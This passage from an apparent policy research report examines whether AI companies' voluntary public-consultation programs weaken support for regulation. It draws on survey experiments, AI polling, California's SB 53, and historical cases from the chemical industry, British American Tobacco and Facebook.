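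A public-input program could send a signal of this kind, but only about the cost of consulting people, not the cost of safety testing or legal liability. OpenAI's grants showed that a team could build and test a consultation method for $100,000, so a legislator could reasonably conclude that every large AI company can afford to consult the public. A duty to consult would also do little to handicap a large competitor. One economist told Wei and colleagues that the idea of regulation as a barrier to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars.

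Voluntary action can also raise expectations. Lyon and his co-authors suggested that activists might win stronger controls by building on an industry's voluntary efforts. A company that has said the public should help decide how its chatbot behaves may struggle to explain why the public shouldn't have a say in whether it releases its next model.

Some voluntary programs even create a lobby for legislation. Lyon describes how the George W. Bush administration promised to give companies credit for early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions if limits ever became compulsory. The credits were worthless without a law, so the companies that earned them had a reason to want one. The nonprofits and researchers who develop consultation methods for AI companies are in a somewhat similar position, because a law that required consultations would increase demand for their work.

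Participants may want regulation, as most respondents to Anthropic's 2026 survey did. Such a result also undermines the assumption behind preemption that the public finds it expensive to organize. A company that consults the public pays to recruit people, inform them and bring them together, and it may publish what they agree on. If they agree that they want a law, the company has paid for some of the organizing that campaigners would otherwise have had to do.

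### When lawmakers adopt a voluntary practice

Sometimes a voluntary practice supplies the text of a law instead of preventing it. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for its own handling of dangerous capabilities, and other large developers later published similar safety frameworks. One think tank expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation.

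California then made the frameworks compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with civil penalties for violations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

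In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice, but found that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. If the frameworks were meant to prevent a law, they failed in California, where the inconsistent and incomplete reporting gave legislators a reason to pass one.

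But SB 53 also leaves much of the old arrangement in place. Each company still sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and chooses its own safeguards. The law is stricter than the voluntary frameworks but milder than SB 1047. The frameworks may have helped move legislators toward this milder version, although Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had already given them a strong reason to ask for less.

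A company may welcome a law of this kind. The former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into regulation, because this spares them new costs and forces competitors to meet the same standard. Anthropic supported SB 53 while several industry associations opposed it, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Anthropic may have acted out of that commercial interest, a sincere belief in the law, or both.

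SB 53 doesn't do the same for public-input programs, since none of the ten subjects is consultation with the public. If a later law did require consultation, it could copy the existing programs, requiring companies to ask for the public's views but letting them make every decision themselves. A company that already ran such a program would spend little to comply. It might support the law for that reason, or to head off a stricter one that gave the public a binding say.

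## Do voluntary programs reduce support for regulation?

In survey experiments, people sometimes support a strict law less when they hear that companies are already acting voluntarily. Malhotra and colleagues found this on environmental issues, but mainly in scenarios where every company in the industry took part. Later researchers have found smaller effects, and some have found that voluntary action increases support for a law. Nearly all of this research is about steps such as fishing less or recycling more. No published experiment appears to test whether an AI company's public-input program affects support for regulation.

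### When the whole industry joins

Malhotra and colleagues chose six issues: bluefin tuna, car fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, plastic packaging, wind turbines that kill birds, and neonicotinoids, insecticides that may harm bees. For each issue, they gave arguments for and against a strict law and asked whether the US government should pass it. They then described a milder step companies might take voluntarily and asked again.

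The researchers varied the breadth of these programs (the share of the industry that joined) and their depth (how much the program demanded). For tuna, the law was a ban on sales, and the voluntary step was an agreement not to fish in 40% of the waters where bluefin live in the deep version, or 20% in the shallow one. Respondents said what they would want if all the fishing companies agreed, and if only half did.

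The researchers surveyed 1,708 American adults, 923 government officials and two groups of activists. The activists were 2,374 members, donors and other supporters of the Audubon Society, which protects birds, and 1,722 people who had signed an online petition on climate change that the researchers cosponsored to find them.

On a 100-point scale, the public's support for the strict laws averaged 50 when the question mentioned no voluntary program. It fell by 10 to 11 points when all companies joined one. Among officials, support fell from 39 by 9 to 11 points. When only half the companies joined, support in both groups barely changed. Modest programs also made activists less inclined to seek strict laws.

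In a follow-up with 608 officials, support for regulation fell by 13 points when every company joined, but by only 8 points at 95% participation, 5 points at 75% and 1 point at 55%. When just one company in twenty stayed out, the effect was more than a third smaller. This makes sense if officials see a law mainly as a way to deal with companies that won't act on their own.

Depth mattered much less. Shallow programs reduced support among the public and officials about as much as deep ones did, so an industry could get most of the political benefit while promising less. One likely reason is that few people know what counts as a demanding promise. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, gives the full wording of the promises. The shallow promise on cars was a minimum of 40 miles per gallon for every new car, when existing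 rules already required an average of 38–39 across cars and light trucks. The shallow promise on tuna was to leave 20% of the bluefin's waters alone, when only 2–3% of the world's oceans had any protection from tuna fishing. People who don't know these baselines can't tell that the tuna promise is a big change and the car promise a small one.

The design may also have made breadth look more important than it is. Respondents could compare "all" with "half", but each seems to have seen only one depth. They might have cared more about the difference between 40% and 20% if they had seen both promises.

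The questions also gave people no option to support a less strict law. Someone who stopped supporting a ban on genetically modified food because every company had promised to label it might still have wanted a law requiring the labels. The answers therefore show falling support for a particular strict law, but not necessarily for regulation in general.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June and found that support for a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's depended heavily on the alternative. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% did when it was mandatory safety standards. Most of those who chose the ban over no regulation seem to have wanted some kind of binding rule and picked the ban because it was the only one offered.

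### Why other experiments disagree

*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) tested real corporate programs on more than 2,800 Americans. The researchers told some participants about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste, then asked about bills that would put a refundable deposit on bottles. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bills. They improved the company's reputation for morality and credibility, but when Coca-Cola took a position on a bill, participants who had read about the pledges were no more likely than others to adopt that position.

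In another study, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinion as easy to change as possible. They picked neonicotinoids, the issue on which Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest drop in support, and described Walmart's efforts to protect bees, which the environmental group Friends of the Earth had praised. Support for restrictions rose by about 3 points out of 100. The description prompted two reactions that largely cancelled out. Participants who read it were more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support for a law. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the law, which was associated with more support.

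Kim and colleagues also repeated the test of industry-wide action and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had understood the scenario, support fell by less than 2 points, and that drop was only marginally significant. This seriously challenges the original finding of a 10 to 11 point drop. The study doesn't settle whether the effect exists among officials, because it tested only the public.

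In two studies reported in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019), Dana and Nadler found that voluntary action could increase support for a law, and that the effect depended on people's politics. Kim and colleagues, reviewing the earlier research, describe a moderate increase in support after commitments by single companies, particularly among conservatives. A conservative who distrusts regulation may think better of a rule once a large business has shown that it can comply.

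Part of the disagreement probably arises because the researchers asked about different kinds of laws. Dana and Nadler were interested in laws that would require everyone to do what a company had already done. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, a description of their project, gives the example of McDonald's giving up eggs from caged hens and legislators then proposing to ban the cages. McDonald's has then shown that the ban is workable. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond the voluntary step. A promise to label genetically modified food doesn't show that the country could do without such food, and it may make a ban seem excessive.

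If that is right, AI companies' consultations might increase support for a law requiring companies to consult the public but reduce support for one requiring government approval before a model is released.

Credibility may explain some of the rest. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,564 people before a Swiss referendum on how far the state should regulate what companies do abroad. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Self-regulation lowered that figure, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially. Malhotra and colleagues had asked people to suppose that companies would keep their promises, which removes the doubt people would have about real pledges.

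These experiments mostly measure opinions, and people may behave differently when something is at stake. *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) offered Swiss participants a chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund shortly before a referendum on a climate law, then measured their political donations and voting intentions. The offer did not reduce support for the law and may have raised it slightly. A repeat in the United Kingdom gave similar results. The comparison is closest for people who take part in a consultation, because they have also done something themselves and might feel they have done their share. The Swiss result suggests that this feeling, if it exists, doesn't make people less willing to vote for a law.

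Legislators have their own reasons to respond to private action. *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness* (Druckman and Valdes, 2019) reports an experiment with state legislators on "private politics", in which citizens and activists seek change outside government, for example by pressuring companies directly. A consultation could also affect legislators' responsiveness if they came to see chatbot behavior as a matter between companies and their users.

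### From changing conduct to asking for views

Most of the voluntary programs in these experiments changed what companies did, which a consultation alone does not do. People who notice the difference should be less willing to accept a consultation in place of a law.

Two of the programs that Malhotra and colleagues tested were rather like consultations, however. Labels on genetically modified food inform shoppers without changing the food, and the shallow program on neonicotinoids only gave farmers free training in applying the chemicals safely. If people stopped supporting a ban because manufacturers offered training, they might also accept a well-publicized citizens' panel as a sign that an industry was behaving responsibly. The failed replication is a reason not to put much weight on this inference.

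Many AI developers take no part in public-input programs. The follow-up with officials suggests that a program so many companies skip should have little effect on support for regulation. But officials can react only to how many companies they think take part. A legislator who thinks of the AI industry as the makers of two or three famous chatbots may believe that nearly all of it consults the public.

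Everyone in an experiment reads about the program, but most voters probably never hear of it. If one voter in twenty had heard of a consultation and it lowered each of those voters' support for a law by 10 points, average support would fall by only half a point. A company can tell officials about its program directly, however, so the drop in support among officials in the original study is more relevant to AI policy than the drop among the public. Nobody has yet tried to replicate the finding among officials on an AI issue.

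The closest experiment on AI is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered.

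Respondents chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. They preferred governments to technology firms by only about 3 points. Those in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and China favored government rules, those in Brazil slightly favored the firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, the combined sample had no clear preference either.

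People therefore seem to care more about the rules' purpose than about who makes them. A company might face less resistance than its critics expect if it convinced the public that its own rules put safety first. But Lundgren and Tallberg didn't test whether consulting the public, or anything else a company does, can convince people of that.

Other studies suggest that a company won't weaken support for a law just by becoming better liked. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of regulation, but for stronger rules the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how risky people thought AI was. These findings are correlations, but together with the Coca-Cola result they suggest that, to reduce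 support for regulation, a consultation would have to make AI seem less dangerous or the problem closer to being solved.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans messages about AI and the environment, and the positive messages reduced support for AI regulation. The messages were about the technology, not companies' promises. A company's report on its consultation could have a similar effect if it included good news about the product.

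People may also accept a decision more readily when they understand other people's perspectives. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built a system in which an AI interviewer collected people's experiences of a policy issue and a display let others explore them. In an experiment with 181 participants, all of whom saw a decision go against their wishes, those who used the display considered the process more legitimate. A company could use a similar tool to make its rules more acceptable to users who disagree with them. Fulay did not measure whether this would reduce those users' support for regulation.

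### How Americans read the industry's motives

Many Americans are suspicious when AI companies suggest how to regulate AI. The polling company Verasight sponsored its own survey of 1,690 adults in June 2026 and published the results in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). When asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed, 43% said the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, which is nearly two thirds of those who gave an opinion. Only 9% said they were designed mainly to protect the public, 15% thought the two motives were equally strong, and 33% didn't know enough to say.

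Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes this as distrust of attempts to "self-regulate". However, the question was about laws the companies had recommended, not voluntary programs. People might view a consultation more favorably because it involves members of the public, or they might see it as another attempt to self-regulate. A public dispute at the time between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model may also have affected the answers.

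The AI Policy Institute asked more directly about voluntary arrangements in its own June poll. Likely voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The preference for government is much clearer than in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, perhaps because voters were choosing on that point alone instead of weighing it against safety.

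Support for required review is high enough that a majority would still favor it if a consultation lowered support by 10 points, roughly the effect Malhotra and colleagues found for an entire industry. A drop of that size could matter more for a less popular proposal, or in a legislature where a few votes decide a bill.

Voluntary programs may do less to reduce support for regulation among people who suspect companies' motives. Kolcava and Bernauer (2021), in *Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?*, surveyed 1,677 people in Switzerland about environmental policy. Respondents who believed companies go green only under pressure were more likely to think business obstructs the government's efforts, while those who saw business and government as working together were more supportive of self-regulation. If Americans think about AI in a similar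 way, a voluntary program is least likely to win over the people most worried about companies' motives.

However, a company that the public distrusts has more to gain from letting a citizens' panel speak for it. No poll has yet measured whether people believe such a panel when they know a company chose its questions and paid for it.

### The missing experiment

The wording that Malhotra and colleagues used could be adapted to AI with few changes. Researchers would give everyone the same short account of a proposed law, with an argument on each side, and assign people at random to one of five groups:

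- The control group reads nothing about voluntary action.
- A consultation group learns that AI companies have asked a representative sample of the public how their models should behave, and that the companies will decide what to do with the answers.
- A third group reads the same account and learns that the companies then changed their models in line with the answers.
- A fourth group reads instead that the companies have promised to let outside experts test their models before release.
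- The last group reads about the consultation along with a critic's reply that the public had no power over the outcome.

Comparing the control group with the consultation group would show whether asking for people's views alone reduces support for a law. The group that reads about changed models would show whether people want to see results, and the last group would show whether the accusation of participation washing cancels any effect.

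The promise of outside testing allows a comparison with voluntary changes in company conduct, which the environmental experiments tested. AI companies have made real promises of this kind, including commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should disclose how they keep such promises in a form that outsiders can verify. With a real commitment and a real consultation, participants would not be asked to assume that companies keep their word.

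Each participant should be able to choose between no law, a mild law and a strict one. The mild law might require companies to publish their safety tests, and the strict one might require government approval before release. This would distinguish people who no longer want any law from those who now prefer a milder one. Asking about a law that requires companies to consult the public would also test whether a voluntary practice increases support for making it compulsory. Researchers could vary whether one company, half the industry or all of it had joined the voluntary program. They could also give participants a small sum that they could donate to a campaign for the law.

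The study would have to be large enough to detect small effects. The 3-point rise that Kim and colleagues found was about one seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 7², or about 770, people in each group. Five groups would take about 3,850 people, and more if the study also varied how many companies had joined. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 70 people per group.

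Officials matter more here but are harder to recruit. A sample of 923, as in the original study, would put about 185 officials in each of the five groups. If their answers varied about as much as the public's, that would be enough to detect a drop of around 6 points. It would detect an effect as large as the one Malhotra and colleagues reported, but could easily miss one the size Kim and colleagues found.

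## What happened when other industries consulted the public under threat of regulation?

Until someone runs that experiment, the nearest substitute is the record of other industries that asked outsiders for advice while governments were considering regulating them. The US chemical industry did this after the Bhopal disaster, British American Tobacco (BAT) after British health officials restricted contact with it, and Facebook after a revolt by its users. Governments still imposed new binding regulation on all three. We can learn more from these cases about why the companies consulted people, and what those people achieved, than about whether consultation delayed or weakened any law.

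### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. It killed at least 2,000 people by the company's count and more than 5,000 by the Indian government's. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites figures showing that the share of people in the United States with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except near the plants, people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones.

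The industry's trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1988 with a program called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes of practice on matters from preventing pollution to dealing with neighbors. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short. The association added a national Public Advisory Panel in 1989. Many plants also consulted groups of local residents, called community advisory panels, about their operations.

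In his memoir *My Seven Years as a Corporate Token*, Partridge (2001), a philosopher who joined the national panel in 1994, recalls industry leaders remarking when the program began that "if we don't clean up our act, then the government will." This is the preemption motive stated directly, but Partridge doesn't name the speakers and joined the panel five years after it started.

Peter Sandman, a consultant on how to talk to the public about risk, made a similar point to the industry itself. In a 1990 speech, reprinted with a new introduction in *Addressing Skepticism about Responsible Care* (Sandman, 2001), he urged the association to admit that it was changing under public and legal pressure. He listed "getting ahead of the regulatory curve" among the commercial benefits, along with fewer lawsuits and better relations with neighbors and activists. He thought the industry should be open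 that avoiding regulation was one of several reasons for the change.

Givel, in *Motivation of chemical industry social responsibility through Responsible Care* (2007), also used the association's internal papers to argue that the program was a publicity effort to stave off regulation, according to a summary in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. The Environmental Working Group's *Polling, PR and propaganda* (2001), which drew on internal papers too, reported that the association tested the program's messages in polls and focus groups before advertising it. By 1990 the association was aiming its publicity at ten audiences, which included federal, state and local officials but also employees, shareholders, teachers and people who lived near plants. That list fits a general effort to repair the industry's reputation at least as well as a plan to stop particular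 laws.

If the program was meant to keep Congress from acting, it didn't work. Congress had already passed a law in 1986 that made plants report their toxic releases, and in 1990 it greatly strengthened the Clean Air Act. While it consulted the public, the association also lobbied against disclosure laws. PBS's *Trade Secrets* describes industry documents that set out a strategy to stop or weaken these laws, backed by a fund of millions of dollars.

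### What the national panel achieved

The panel had about 15 members at a time, including scientists, environmental activists and a community organizer who had spent 15 years working for a labor organization. They received no pay. Over 12 years, 33 people served, and they put in an estimated 10,000 hours over 49 weekends. In its farewell message, the American Chemistry Council Public Advisory Panel (2001) wrote that it had helped shape the codes, encouraged the local panels and persuaded the industry to let outsiders check companies' management systems. (The association had renamed itself the American Chemistry Council in 2000.)

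The panel influenced the publicity too. According to Sandman, the industry had planned to keep quiet about Responsible Care until it had results to show, but the panel strongly advised against waiting. Some of the publicity that critics object to was therefore in line with the panel's advice.

The association kept control of nearly everything else. *Corporate Self-Regulation*, Partridge's later account, says that it picked the members without asking the existing panel, set the agenda and chose who would present to them. The panel had no research budget and no staff except its facilitators, whose fairness Partridge praised. Members did get several hours at each meeting to talk without anyone from the industry in the room. An internal budget shows that the association set aside $150,000 for the panel in 1993–94. In the same period, according to the Environmental Working Group, the industry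 set aside $8.5 million a year for advertising.

This is placation on Arnstein's ladder, because panel members could advise and sometimes persuade, but the association decided. Yet the association claimed in a 1996 brochure, which Partridge quotes, that through the panel "the public is directly involved in shaping the initiative". That claim comes close to democratic cover, because the "public" was about 15 people whom the association had selected.

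Lobbying troubled the panel most. In 1992 it told the Chemical Manufacturers Association that some of the association's lobbying conflicted with the principles of Responsible Care, particularly on openness and on reducing the use of toxic chemicals. Lobbyists at member companies worried about the conflict too, because it could make both the program and the lobbying less effective. A staff team investigated. *Advocacy and Responsible Care*, an internal association paper from 1993, reports the team's conclusion that the concerns "were usually misunderstandings". The team proposed discussion papers, training sessions and a procedure for resolving conflicts.

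The panel's criticism reached a committee of the association's board and drew a response, but the association treated it largely as a communication problem. In this episode, at least, staff thought the panel was making the lobbyists' work harder rather than helping them.

Partridge recalls that lobbying remained the panel's main concern every year. Members heard from outside sources that after Republicans won Congress in 1994, industry officials had met privately with party leaders and virtually written the party's revision of the Clean Water Act. If the reports were true, the industry was trying to weaken a major environmental law without consulting the public panel that was advising it on acting responsibly.

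### How the panel ended

In Partridge's first two years, the panel met four times a year, generally for three days. From 1997 it met three times a year for two days. The association brought it fewer drafts to comment on and more finished policies. Presenters would hand out reports published weeks or months earlier and talk through them, so members could not read them in advance. In 2000 the association presented its new name and slogan as already decided. The panel disliked the name and made fun of the slogan.

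In late October 2000, the association told members that it was reviewing the panel's future and would phone them with a decision in mid-November. The presidential election took place on 7 November, but its outcome was disputed until the Supreme Court ruled for George W. Bush on 12 December. A couple of days later, members got the call telling them the panel was over.

Partridge suggests that the association was waiting to see who won the 2000 presidential election, because a panel would be useful protection under Al Gore and a Democratic Congress but unnecessary under George W. Bush. He calls this speculation, and his memoir offers other explanations. The executives who had started Responsible Care were retiring, the panel had just ridiculed an expensive rebranding, and the association had been cutting back the meetings for years.

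The association's next step doesn't fit his theory very well either. It set up a successor, the Leadership Dialogue, which lasted until 2006. If the association had wanted a panel only as protection against a hostile government, it would have had little reason to start another one under Bush. It may have wanted better-known and more agreeable advisers, as Partridge suspected, but that motive isn't necessarily about regulation.

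In its farewell message, the panel advised any successors to insist on an equal say over the agenda, because good answers are of little use if nobody has asked the right questions. It wanted advisers to see policies before the association committed to them. It also wanted the advisers to include more critics than supporters, and people outside the industry to help choose them. The association could have granted all of this without giving up its final say.

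### Whether the program reduced pollution

A voluntary program is harder to dismiss as a show if it changes what companies do. Two studies have tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. Both measured the overall effect of membership, so they can't show what the advisory panels contributed.

King and Lenox used the toxic release reports that 3,606 plants had to file under the 1986 law, covering 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. After the program began, members improved more slowly than other companies.

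When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies or plants, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that test could detect an effect only from companies that joined or left after 1990, and few did. King and Lenox therefore warned against strongly asserting that the program had slowed its members' progress, though they were more confident that it had not sped it up. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and they suggested that the program may have helped by drawing attention to companies outside it.

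Simply comparing members with non-members can mislead because companies choose whether to join. If the companies that found pollution hardest to cut joined to get help, the program would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this problem in a study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. For companies with several plants, they predicted whether a plant would be in the program partly from the circumstances of its owner's other plants. If Dow Chemical came under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, it would have more reason to join, and joining would bring its Louisiana plant into the program for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

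They found that, on average, membership did not reduce a plant's pollution relative to its number of employees. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7–9% higher than that of comparable non-members. The average for all plants was falling by about 6% a year, so joining would have cancelled out about a year of progress. The method assumes that better technology at one of a company's plants doesn't make it much cheaper to cut pollution at the others. This is debatable for companies whose plants share engineers, though the researchers could partly test it with statistical checks.

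Sandman took a more favorable view, writing in 2001 that Responsible Care had been more successful "as performance than as rhetoric". He credited it with steadily raising standards in areas such as process safety and product stewardship (managing a chemical's risks after it leaves the plant). The pollution studies did not measure either of these, so he could be right about them. Partridge, too, was impressed by the plants he visited and by statistics showing fewer accidents and toxic releases. But releases were also falling at companies outside the program, so the drop among members is weak evidence that the program worked.

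Sandman also had a stake in the program's success. He had been a paid adviser to chemical companies, and according to Burton's *Community Advisory Panels* (1999), he had told a Dow executive after Bhopal that the industry needed to create ways to rebuild trust.

Both pollution studies cover the years before the early 2000s, when the association began requiring outside certification. The program that the researchers found inadequate was therefore weaker than the present one, which requires third-party audits. The national panel had pushed for outside evaluation from early on, and the change may be its most lasting achievement if its pressure contributed to it.

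### The local panels

The community advisory panels have lasted much longer than the national one. There were over 200 by 1994, according to Lynn and Chess's *Community advisory panels within the chemical industry*, and over 300 in 2000. The American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry*, a recent overview, reports nearly 230.

Lynn and Chess warned that the panels could become "vehicles of persuasion" instead of changing how plants operated. The best evidence on this comes from *Chemical industry's community advisory panels* (Lynn and colleagues, 2000), a national survey of panel members and the company representatives who worked with them. Lynn and colleagues concluded that the panels alerted companies to local concerns and built trust between members and the plants, but did less to change environmental performance and struggled to serve as a link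 to the wider community.

The makeup of the panels may help explain this. Businesses were well represented, but environmental groups, community organizations and health professionals were not, and these were the people most likely to think that a panel should influence the plant's safety and environmental record. Most community members also thought that access to independent technical experts made a panel more effective, but most company representatives did not. Without such experts, residents have to rely largely on the plant's account of its risks.

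Other industries copied the chemical industry's local panels. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), computer and electronics companies looked to the panels when they wanted better relations with their neighbors, partly because these companies brought out new products quickly and so had more need to streamline regulatory procedures. A company that wants a faster permit isn't necessarily trying to stop a law, so this motive differs from preemption, though both concern regulation. Local panels may serve the same purpose for chemical plants, which need permits and their neighbors' goodwill whichever party controls Congress. That would explain why so many panels have survived for decades.

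### British American Tobacco's "platforms for dialogue"

BAT's managers left a much fuller record of their reasons. Lawsuits in the United States forced the tobacco companies to release their internal documents, which anyone can now search online. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Access to Policy Élites* (Fooks, Gilmore and colleagues, 2011) uses these documents to study how BAT regained access to the British government. It draws on 9,603 documents, many of them duplicates, and examines 764 from 1998 to 2000 in detail.

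British American Tobacco (BAT) had easy access to British ministers for decades. In 1997 the Labour Party won power after promising to ban tobacco advertising, and the Department of Health restricted its contact with the industry. In October 1998 Martin Broughton, BAT's chairman, wrote to the company's businesses around the world that it had to become known as trustworthy and responsive in order to "gain the access and influence that we need externally".

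BAT decided to publish social reports, which are audits of a company's social performance, and to hold discussions with outsiders as part of the process. Its documents consistently cited "facilitating access to hitherto 'uncooperative' opinion-formers" as an advantage of such dialogue. In a budget drafted in 1998, a consultant recommended choosing projects with high political priority that would help build "platforms for dialogue" with rule-makers in several countries. These documents are much stronger evidence of motive than anything in the chemical case, because people inside the company or working for it wrote them while planning the program.

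The documents also show that in January 2000 Broughton asked the health secretary, Alan Milburn, for a meeting and was refused. Three months later he wrote to the prime minister, Tony Blair, arguing for lower tobacco taxes. At the end he added two lines about Partnership for Change, a set of proposals that included forums on responsible marketing, research into safer cigarettes and a group of teenagers who would write messages for other teenagers about smoking. Blair rejected all of Broughton's arguments about tax but replied that health officials would be "very happy" to discuss the partnership. Broughton sent a copy of the reply to the department's most senior civil servant, and a BAT scientist soon got a meeting.

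BAT wanted that meeting to be about safer cigarettes and how to communicate risk, and it was. By offering to work together, the company gained access that it could not have gained by asking for lower taxes. The official in charge pointed out that the industry was suing the government at the time, but he was willing to proceed step by step.

A second study, *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Fooks, Gilmore and colleagues, 2012), drew on fewer documents (7,987) but examined more of them in detail (over 1,784). It describes how BAT mapped its stakeholders, the people and institutions with the most effect on its business. BAT sorted them into "decision-makers" and "influencers", surveyed how hostile they were and how open to changing their minds, and used the results to score them on "attitude" and "flexibility". It then used the maps to identify those whom head office should manage.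 According to Fooks and colleagues, a key aim was to divide the alliances that supported tobacco control.

Even at BAT, politics wasn't the only motive. In 1996 a market research company interviewed 12 senior head office staff in confidence. Many wanted BAT to improve its image partly because they were tired of defending their jobs in social settings, sometimes to the friends and families of smokers who had died.

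Fooks and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their evidence. They tried and failed to interview the officials named in the documents, so they had only the company's side of the story. Internal papers can be read in several ways and may reflect personal ambition or office politics, but the researchers still thought them a better guide to motive than interviews with executives who have reputations to protect. In the 2011 study, once the researchers noticed that access was an important theme, they searched for the initiatives and people connected with it. Their results therefore show that BAT wanted access, but not how much this mattered compared with its other reasons.

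BAT got its meetings but not the policies it wanted. Some officials stressed that agreeing to listen did not make government policy negotiable, and Parliament banned most tobacco advertising in 2002. Fooks and colleagues suspect the same approach would achieve more in countries where officials are friendlier to the industry or know less about it.

Unlike most AI companies, BAT also picked people for its dialogue based on their influence. A representative sample of the public consists mostly of people with no influence over legislation, so recruiting one is a poor way to win over a hostile official. The people BAT picked are more comparable to the academics and nonprofits who help AI companies run these programs, and to the officials to whom companies later present the results. If an AI company had scored those people for attitude and flexibility, that would be the same kind of evidence.

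### Facebook's votes

Facebook, now part of Meta, went further than either industry and gave its users a vote. In February 2009, a consumer blog pointed out that the site's new terms of service seemed to let it keep using users' content after they closed their accounts. Many users protested, and a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, prepared a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. Facebook restored the old terms within days. It then promised to let users comment on future rule changes and, if enough of them commented, vote on the changes.

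Facebook's user votes were binding only if at least 30% of active users took part. At the first vote, in April 2009, Facebook had about 200 million users, so the threshold was about 60 million votes. Roughly 665,000 people voted, and about three quarters of them supported the company's new terms. In June 2012, about 343,000 of roughly 900 million users voted. Facebook adopted its proposed changes even though 87% of those voters opposed them.

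In late 2012 Facebook proposed ending the votes, arguing that the system encouraged a large number of comments instead of good ones. About 669,000 people took part in the last vote, and 88% wanted to keep the right to vote. By then a binding result required about 300 million votes, and Facebook abolished the system.

Formally, this gave users more power than any chemical or tobacco company had offered, and more than AI companies have offered since. But the threshold left them very little power in practice, because the highest turnout in the three votes was about a ninetieth of what the rule required. Facebook may have set the threshold to stop a small group of activists from dictating the rules for everyone else. After the first vote, though, it knew that 30% turnout was far out of reach, and it didn't lower the threshold.

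Facebook's user votes did not prevent regulatory action. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of deceiving users about their privacy, and a settlement that became final in August 2012 required 20 years of independent privacy audits. Facebook ended the votes four months later. Perhaps they no longer offered protection once the FTC had acted, or perhaps the company was tired of a system that hardly anyone used. The timing fits both explanations, and choosing between them would require internal records like BAT's.

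### Why the known cases are not a fair sample

Tobacco is the best-documented case because tobacco companies were sued for selling products that killed people and lying about it. Companies with less to hide are less likely to have their files opened, so the available files can make avoiding regulation look like a more common motive than it is. Suppose 100 companies consult the public under threat of regulation, and 20 of them do it mainly to avoid a law. Lawsuits expose the files of 10 of those 20, but of only 2 of the other 80. A reader of the available files would find that motive at 10 of 12 companies, or 83%, when the true figure is 20%.

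The chemical industry's documents have a similar problem, since many of them also became public through lawsuits. *Unveiling chemical industry secrets* (2025), a review of research based on such documents, found six articles on how companies used self-regulation to resist outside rules. These articles are useful evidence about the companies whose documents researchers could read, but they can't show how common the practice is elsewhere.

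The known cases could also understate how often companies consult the public to avoid regulation. A company that heads off a law may never face the investigation that would reveal how it did so, and cautious executives may not put their reasons in writing. The known cases probably include too many companies with bad motives and too few whose plans worked.

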